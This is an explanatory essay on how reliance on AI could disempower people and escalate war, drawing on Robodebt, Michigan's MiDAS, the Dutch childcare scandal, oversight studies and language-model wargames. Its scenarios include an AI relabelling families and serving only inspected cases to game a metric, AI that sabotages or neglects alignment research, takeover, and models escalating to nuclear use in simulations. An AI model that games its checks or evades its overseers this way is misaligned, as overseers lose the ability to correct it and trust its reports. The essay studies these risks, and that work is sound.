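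Governments also need people to enforce their orders. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, or can stand aside while others overthrow the government, so rulers have to avoid doing too much harm to the groups their forces come from. Automated forces would remove this limit, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. Officials and judges also limit a government's power when they use discretion in applying the law. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need another AI to find out what their rights are.

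Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI anyway, without any conspiracy. States fear falling behind rivals, especially in military uses. AI administration would be cheaper and faster, and AI officials, if the government can control them, would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people less useful before AI could match them.

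The obvious remedies can reduce one harm but give the state more power over its citizens. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would protect people from poverty. But citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it for money, which would give it more leverage over them and leave them with less over it. Giving the state power over AI-made media to protect people from manipulation would also give it more power over what its citizens can learn.

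The claim about dependence plausibly describes states' incentives, but incentives only partly explain how states behave. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but pay relatively little tax on work and rarely serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count within a system that still needs everyone else's work. Neither example shows what would happen if a state needed almost none of its citizens.

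The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. In the relative version, crime might fall, services improve and elections continue. The absolute version could come about if AI-run activities outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if governments came to treat people as a security risk. The paper says that extinction could plausibly follow. This is the least well-supported part of the argument, because a rich state could keep its population alive with a small fraction of its resources, and the paper does not estimate how strong the pressure against doing so would be.

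### Three failures that need different remedies

Accounts of delegation often run together three failures, which the housing ministry can help to separate.

The system might be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a new kind of tenancy becomes common after the system is trained, and the system misclassifies those tenants. It has no aim that conflicts with the ministry's, and an independent survey would expose the error. The ministry could then correct the system without resistance.

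Alternatively, the system might be misaligned and hold real authority. A system that pursues a low homelessness figure has a reason to relabel families, and a survey might not be enough to stop it. If the ministry used the survey to retrain the system, a capable enough system might learn to house only the families inspectors were likely to visit. Christiano's first scenario and the production web describe this kind of failure.

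The system might also do exactly what a few people tell it to. A minister could order it to give flats to families in districts that support her party. Her engineers would find no fault, because the system would be working as ordered. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Past coups needed willing soldiers and officials, but AI could replace those who refuse. Better alignment with the leader's instructions would make such a coup easier. Safeguards include systems that refuse unlawful orders and records that courts and opposition parties can inspect.

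These failures can also lead to one another. A leader who had replaced disloyal soldiers with AI would have few people left to restrain the AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique presented as very rough notes after a couple of days' work, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on misalignment or on power passing to a small group. It questions how the people in charge would lose power too if AI reliably served them, since the leaders of the main AI powers and companies could ask truthful assistants where their policies were heading. Its guess is that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

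That figure is only a guess, but the challenge behind it is good. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how heads of government would lose their own influence. For most citizens, though, it may matter little whether those leaders keep it. Even according to the critique, ordinary people could lose power through markets and competition without anyone staging a coup, and this is a distinct point worth making.

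### Could people take the decisions back?

Because the process is gradual, people would have time to see it coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this makes it less urgent than a takeover or a coup, in which powerful opponents would be working to prevent any response. People could study the problem as it developed and use much better AI to solve it. They would also have more reason to act as more of them lost out.

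Carl Shulman similarly argued in the comments on Christiano's post that halfway outcomes were unstable. If AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost all control. The 2025 critique makes a similar prediction, that a large AI workforce doing alignment research will either make rapid progress or be misaligned enough to obstruct the work. It allows one exception, that the AI might neither sabotage the research nor put much effort into it.

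In 2019, Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. He described a slow failure because he thought that, if people did fail, they would probably have solved the most obvious problems first. He also said the slow period might last only a short time before machines took over by force. If so, people might not have the time to respond that the critique depends on.

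Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected early mistakes to slow adoption. In his example, an AI system told to reduce recorded crime makes the crime report form longer. People soon notice and correct it, and after several such failures they trust these systems less. This seems right for mistakes ordinary people can see, but it offers less protection in a case like year 6 of the housing example, where the ministry had cancelled the survey that would have shown the mistake.

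Governments have abandoned faulty automated schemes before, as Australia did with Robodebt, its automated recovery of welfare debts, but they still had other ways to do the work. The housing ministry could have kept the ability to reverse course by leaving 300 trained officials to decide 6,000 applications a month, a fifth of the total, without AI. They would have stayed in practice and provided an independent check on the system. At 90% accuracy instead of 95%, they would also have made about 300 more mistakes a month than the AI, and the families affected would have a fair complaint. Any finance minister would be tempted to stop funding these officials, particularly after several years without a crisis.

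Governments therefore have some choice over whether they can take decisions back from AI. A government can count the people who can do a job without AI, rehearse a shutdown and measure how long the backlog takes to clear. The argument that AI will gradually disempower people is strongest where these precautions would put a government at a disadvantage against its competitors, and weakest in services such as housing, where no foreign rival gains much from a country's caution.

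### Would law and elections prevent it?

Voters can dismiss a minister, and courts can strike down an unlawful decision. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore predicts that people with formal power over the state will keep it if AI is aligned. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while the important decisions were made elsewhere. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, and an oversight board might need AI to understand what it was overseeing.

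This would weaken elections more in some areas than in others. Voters can tell when they have no home or no job, regardless of the official figures. They would find it much harder to judge whether a complicated change in financial rules had made the country less safe.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios like these treat society as passive. He argues that Kasirzadeh's scenarios and those of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising, and Hollywood writers have already used a strike to demand rules on AI.

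He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A process that goes far in one country might stall in another. Kulveit and colleagues forecast global and permanent disempowerment, and these differences are a good reason to doubt that it would be global.

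It is a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI spreading. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, so the result could be a long conflict between two camps. The charge of passivity is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and argue that companies would use their wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that AI policing could make protest ineffective. They treat these struggles only briefly, though, and Jedlička's criticism applies better to that.

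### Would competing systems keep one another honest?

A government could buy AI systems from several suppliers and have the systems check one another's work. This would catch many mistakes if they did not share training data or methods. It would do less to counter pressures that affect all the suppliers, such as a ministry's preference for whichever system reports the best figures.

Kulveit and colleagues raise the same doubt about whole institutions. People expect governments to restrain markets, and public opinion to restrain governments, but these connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence policy and culture. If AI enriched companies that benefit from weak rules, those companies could spend more on keeping the rules weak.

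Competition between states might be easier to restrain, because only a few lead in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by breaking an agreement once but both do better if they keep it. Suppose two states each score 3 points in a year when both keep people in charge of key decisions, and 1 point when both hand those decisions to AI. If only one hands them over, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

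In a single year, handing over always pays. Now suppose each state keeps people in charge until the other stops doing so and then hands over for good, and δ is the chance that the contest continues for another year. The expected totals are:

- Keep people in charge: 3 / (1 − δ)
- Hand over now: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping people in charge is at least as good as handing decisions to AI whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so two states that expect a long rivalry could keep an agreement to do so. The agreement would break down if one year's lead could settle the contest permanently, or if neither state could tell what the other had done. Military AI might meet both conditions.

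Agreement is easier in a world with only a few AI powers, but power is also more concentrated. Spreading power among many makes the competition harder to control.

### Might people be better governed?

Refusing help from AI also harms people. In its first year, the housing system would have prevented 1,500 wrong decisions a month if the ministry had followed all its recommendations. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human rulers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI government might bring large benefits, but doubt that the benefits would last once the state no longer needed the people who received them.

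The critique replies that people would still have money. In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to labour. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, that share would go to the machines' human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Human customers would then continue to decide what the economy produced, and culture would have to appeal to them. But the critique concedes that only a small fraction of people own significant capital, so its argument is stronger for humanity as a whole keeping its influence than for most individuals keeping theirs.

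The critique also includes an attempt at the strongest case against its own position, which proved more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others come to believe that AI systems deserve resources for their own projects, even worthless ones. Accurate warnings are available, but most people choose not to listen, so no one has to seize power or conceal anything. The scenario does require people to keep making that choice for years, including leaders with a great deal to lose.

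## What has happened when governments relied on automated decisions?

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have used automated systems to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. Each government wrongly pursued thousands of people and took years to correct its mistakes. Courts, auditors and official inquiries have since documented the failures. The systems applied fixed rules or fairly simple statistics, so these cases are better evidence about institutions than about advanced AI.

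### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt system ran from July 2015. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) explains.

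Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The year's income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the first 13 fortnights, although every report was accurate. An expert witness to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have this problem because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

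The government treated the difference as evidence of a debt unless people supplied better information. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials had good reason to expect this. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, compared averaged debts with manual calculations in 2014 and found that just over 95% of the averaged debts were different. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated this way might be inconsistent with that law.

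The proposal survived because it was expected to produce large savings, which ministers were pressing for. Officials removed the references to averaging, and the version that reached a Cabinet committee in 2015 said the government would not change how it assessed income. In a trial that year, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a briefing after the trial, but it never went to the department's head.

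Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported problems to her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. By then, charities and journalists were also criticising the scheme. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at that point. Instead, the minister used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

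The bodies that should have stopped the scheme failed too:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry in 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false account of how the scheme had changed. Both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence.
- In March 2017, a tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but carried on averaging in other people's cases.
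- Human Services hired consultants to review the scheme, and its head decided that they should not deliver their critical report.
- Social Services paid a law firm for advice on averaging in 2018 and left the advice in draft.

Court cases led the government to change its approach. Progress in Political Economy describes how Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged a debt of more than A$3,700 claimed from a former student, Madeleine Masterton, in February 2019. Within a week the government cut the debt to about A$600, and it then dropped the rest, which avoided a ruling. A second former student, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave his opinion on averaging. The minister received it on 29 October and announced on 19 November that the government would no longer raise debts solely by averaging.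 That was about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry.

The scheme cost far more than it saved. The government had budgeted for total savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The royal commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of that, and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. Compensation has since added to the cost. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes a second agreement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. The agreement provides A$475 million for people harmed by the scheme, on top of refunds and about A$112 million that the government had paid in 2022. Some payments will not begin until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

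The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each, and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. That total is very close to the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements. If it was calculated that way, most of it is money the government never had a right to, so the royal commission's figure is a better guide to what the scheme itself wasted.

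The worst harm went beyond money. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The court and later inquiries differed on how far this was deliberate. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think of it as a "stuff-up". The royal commission, after examining internal emails and legal advice, found that some officials had knowingly misled the Cabinet and the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. It referred neither for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

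### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's system, MiDAS, had more authority than Robodebt because it could decide that someone had committed fraud. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the US$47 million system began deciding unemployment insurance cases by itself in October 2013. It also searched six years of old claims and accused some people over benefits from as far back as 2007.

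The state had much the same financial motive as Australia. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024).

The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Timely appeals would likely have exposed the problem quickly. One man told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address and treated his silence as an admission. The state claimed more than US$25,000 from him and took money from his wages, and he worked 12-hour days to cope.

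The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed the cases itself. It reported partial results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final count. The published error rates for MiDAS cover different groups of cases, though people often quote only one.

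| Share wrong or reversed | Cases covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Findings that no person had reviewed | InsuranceNewsNet |
| 92% | Findings that people appealed | Open Minds |
| 47.5% | Cases the agency reviewed in early 2017 | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| 70% | More than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed | WKAR |

The 92% figure probably overstates the error rate among all the people accused, since those who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. The 70% figure is more useful because it covers so many cases, about 44,000 of which the agency reversed. *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017), a union newspaper article, gives the reversal rate as 85%, which does not fit those counts. Even at the lowest rate in the table, nearly half the accusations were not upheld.

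Michigan admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions. It refunded US$20.8 million but resisted paying damages for years. The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a US$20 million settlement with people who said it had seized their property without due process. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people would share it, an average of US$6,250 each before legal fees. Michigan Public reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, so fewer than one in ten shared in the settlement.

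### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Automation played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

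The treatment that followed was what ruined families. Officials interpreted the law to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, had to repay the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government later recognised many more.

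Many of these families were never flagged by the model. Fraud teams had investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers. The scandal therefore shows less about algorithms, and more about harsh rules that nobody would reconsider, than people often assume.

As in Australia, the warnings came early. In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but managers did not act on her memo. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 200 families the same year. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, nevertheless upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

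The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. For 26,000 parents, that alone would come to €780 million.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Robodebt shows that human review, which governments usually promise after scandals like these, can achieve little. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but over the next three financial years the government still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. Even careful staff could not correct a faulty rule that they had to apply.

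Experiments test whether people notice that a particular recommendation is wrong. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make a decision about teachers' contracts and gave them a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They looked for automation bias and for what they called selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

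- In the first study, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.
- The second study, with 904 participants, found the same. But people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.
- The third study involved 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare scandal. It found neither effect.

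Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, because they had no comparable group from before the scandal. The absence of automation bias is only partly reassuring, because people who did not defer to algorithms more than to experts could still have followed bad advice from both.

Advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score made people's predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. This change increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid in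 the loan decisions by 8.3%. Neither effect is large, and the participants were not judges or officials. But a reviewer affected in this way would approve the wrong policy without making any obvious mistake.

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report on an experiment with 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

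Advice from language models may be even harder to check, because it comes with fluent reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial with 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for doctors whose advice contained no errors. The trial was small and concerned medicine, so it gives only a rough idea of what would happen in a benefits office, but it suggests that training people to use AI is not enough for them to catch its mistakes.

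Green drew a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that most people cannot do what these policies ask. The policies can make matters worse by letting an agency adopt a poor system and blame the reviewer when it fails. He proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their oversight works. This seems reasonable, since an agency can test its reviewers by adding known errors to their work and counting how many they catch.

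### What governments let AI decide now

Announcements about AI in government often imply more authority than the systems have. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on a government website, as a minister who would take over public procurement. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the appointment gave the software no legal power of its own. Whether officials examine its recommendations or simply sign them matters more than its formal status.

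The British government has announced AI agents that would help people use public services. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its main website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. Such an assistant can mislead people about what they are entitled to, but it does not decide their claims.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations, including public bodies, to make significant decisions about people entirely by automated means in more circumstances than before. They must tell the person about the decision, let them challenge it and provide human intervention if asked. These safeguards would have helped many people in Michigan if the notices had reached them.

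In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or access to services. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, although officials can grant waivers. Green's objection applies here because an agency could meet the oversight requirement without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

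Since January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, has used private companies and AI in six states to decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse, but this is a weak safeguard if the clinician has little time for each case. The companies earn a share of the money they save, so they have a financial reason to refuse more. Robodebt and MiDAS also began with pressure to save money.

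In these examples, governments have mostly used AI to advise, to sort and to answer questions, while officials keep formal authority. Their authority in practice is harder to judge, because governments rarely publish how often staff overrule a system.

### How well do the old cases fit the larger scenario?

The invented housing ministry came to depend on a system that outperformed its staff. The government's own comparison showed that Robodebt was worse than the manual process from the beginning, and most of the accusations MiDAS produced on its own were false. These cases are therefore poor evidence that governments will hand over control because AI performs so well. They show that a government may hand over decisions even to a machine that performs badly, if it is cheap and is expected to save money.

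The two cases also differ in whether people could switch the system off. The housing minister had to restart her system because too few trained staff remained. In Australia, the minister announced an end to averaging within three weeks of receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion, and the benefits system kept running. Human Services had taken on large numbers of temporary workers because the online part of the scheme had worked so badly. Keeping skilled staff would not have solved Australia's problem, which was that the people with the power to stop the scheme did not want to know it was unlawful.

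The courts, tribunals, legal aid lawyers and journalists who exposed these schemes did not depend on the systems they were challenging, but they still needed years. Elections helped only indirectly. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running, and the royal commission came only after the government changed in 2022. Most victims were poor, and ministers had spent years portraying people like them as cheats, so other voters had little reason to look closely. Errors that affected everyone might have drawn a faster reaction.

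People who take gradual disempowerment seriously argue that the same institutional failures would be much harder to correct with more advanced AI, for reasons of speed, reach and legibility.

On average, Robodebt claimed debts from more than 8,000 people a month. A faster system could do more damage before the first court case, but a government could also use faster software to find and refund the victims.

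A more serious concern is how far one error could spread. Robodebt affected only welfare payments in one country, but a model shared by many departments could spread an error across benefits, taxes and policing. The danger would be greater if courts and ombudsmen also used that model, because the people checking a decision might then repeat its mistake.

Anybody could understand Robodebt's error from one sentence, yet it lasted more than four years. A lawyer challenging a language model's decision might be unable to establish what rule it had followed. But people can find out that a system is often wrong without understanding how it works. The 2014 comparison required only a sample of cases and staff who could work out the right answers by hand. The same test would work on a much more complicated system, provided that the government kept staff who could do this and somebody outside the department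 could see the results.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated systems. An auditor could find an error that affects thousands of people without waiting for each of them to appeal. Australia and Michigan both failed to catch such errors in time.

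## Could reliance on AI start or escalate a war?

A leader warned of incoming nuclear missiles may have less than ten minutes to respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and much of that time goes to detecting it, analysing the data and sending out orders.

Researchers worry that reliance on AI could lead to war even if no AI system aims to start one. In their scenario, armed forces adopt AI to read satellite images, predict what an enemy will do and draw up responses, because it works faster than staff officers. Rivals do the same, so each side has less time to act before the other does. Leaders cannot check the analysis in the time they have, and they get used to accepting it. Then a sensor fault or a misread military exercise leads an AI system to issue a false warning with high confidence. One side moves its forces, the other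 side's systems classify this as preparation for an attack, and one of them fires first because it fears losing the chance.

### False alarms and the man who doubted one

Even an accurate warning system will be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

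P(attack | alarm) ≈ 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If a second system with the same error rate also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91%. If both systems share a flaw, the second alarm may add almost no evidence. Leaders who already believe there is a one in 100 chance of an attack that day should be about 91% sure after a single alarm, so a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already fear an attack.

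On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

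Petrov kept a false warning from being reported up the chain of command as real, though he later said he had been far from certain it was false. Crediting him with preventing a nuclear war single-handedly, as people often do, goes too far, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. To stop the warning, he needed a few minutes and a separate source of information. Faster weapons would take away that time, and software that merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them could take away the separate source.

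A human check can also fail. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence unit shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators, who had very little time, fired.

AI might also make false alarms rarer. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify the information. A good system might have flagged the empty radar screens before Petrov noticed them. But nobody can train or test such a system on a real nuclear attack, because no country with a modern warning system has suffered one.

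### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, after a Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, but two countries at war have no similar body that can make them both pause.

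Speed matters because small reactions compound. Suppose two border-defence systems each answer the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger. If the first incident has a size of 1, the tenth response has a size of 2.6 and the fiftieth 117. Leaders have seven weeks to notice the escalation if officers take a day over each move, but less than a minute if software takes one second. If each response were instead 10% weaker than the last move, the fiftieth would have a size of only 0.005. The designers choose how strongly their own system responds, but they cannot test it against the enemy's real system, which is secret.

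The idea applies best to cyber defences, drones and missile defence, where software may already act within seconds. It applies less well to nuclear missiles, which people have to launch. A flash war could still end in a nuclear one, because leaders might learn of the fighting only after losing ships or satellites and then have to decide how to respond. In 2024 Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. They revisited that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

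### Early wargames with language models

No one has fought a war between nuclear powers with AI advisers, so researchers have used wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight AI agents each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. The same language model controlled all eight agents in any one game. On each turn, an agent chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others peacefully.

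Rivera and colleagues tested five models, and all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began peacefully. The agents tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models dated from 2023 and are now of historical interest, and one had never received the training that makes chatbots less harmful. The researchers also warned that their prompts probably affected the results. They had told the agents that their actions would have real consequences, and had not told them they were in a simulation.

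That experiment included no people, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and language models the same crisis. The 214 experts had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or universities, and formed 48 teams. They advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, first on how to use a new AI weapon and then on what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models each simulated the discussions and decisions of 80 teams.

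The researchers found no significant difference from the teams of human experts on 16 of the game's 21 possible actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose its targets automatically. Payne's later summary of this study, that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, leaves out their greater inclination to hold fire.

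The models were poor substitutes for a team of advisers in other ways. Their simulated discussions contained little disagreement. Describing the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions. Instructions could also have unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the prompt included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

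### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

The best-known recent experiment is by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then privately chose what it would really do. Both sides moved at the same time.

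The models chose from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. Each model played 14 games, and the table shows the share of those games in which it reached each level.

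| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 on the scale, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. But the scale ranks a threat against cities above a real strike on a battlefield, so a model that only threatened cities would also pass 450. The 95% figure, which many headlines repeated, may therefore overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

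No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached 450 in all of them and won 75%. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

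### What the rules contributed

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher-numbered option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. A side that answered a threat with a concession would therefore lose ground faster than one that stood still. Threats against cities also counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers, but they did see the result of each turn. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths, much as the broom's score did not count the flood.

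The prompts also encouraged escalation. The models read in one prompt that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that losing would mean the execution or imprisonment of the country's leaders. Several prompts included warnings that backing down would cause allies to defect or other rivals to attack. A human player who believed all this might have escalated too, but Payne's experiment had no human players for comparison.

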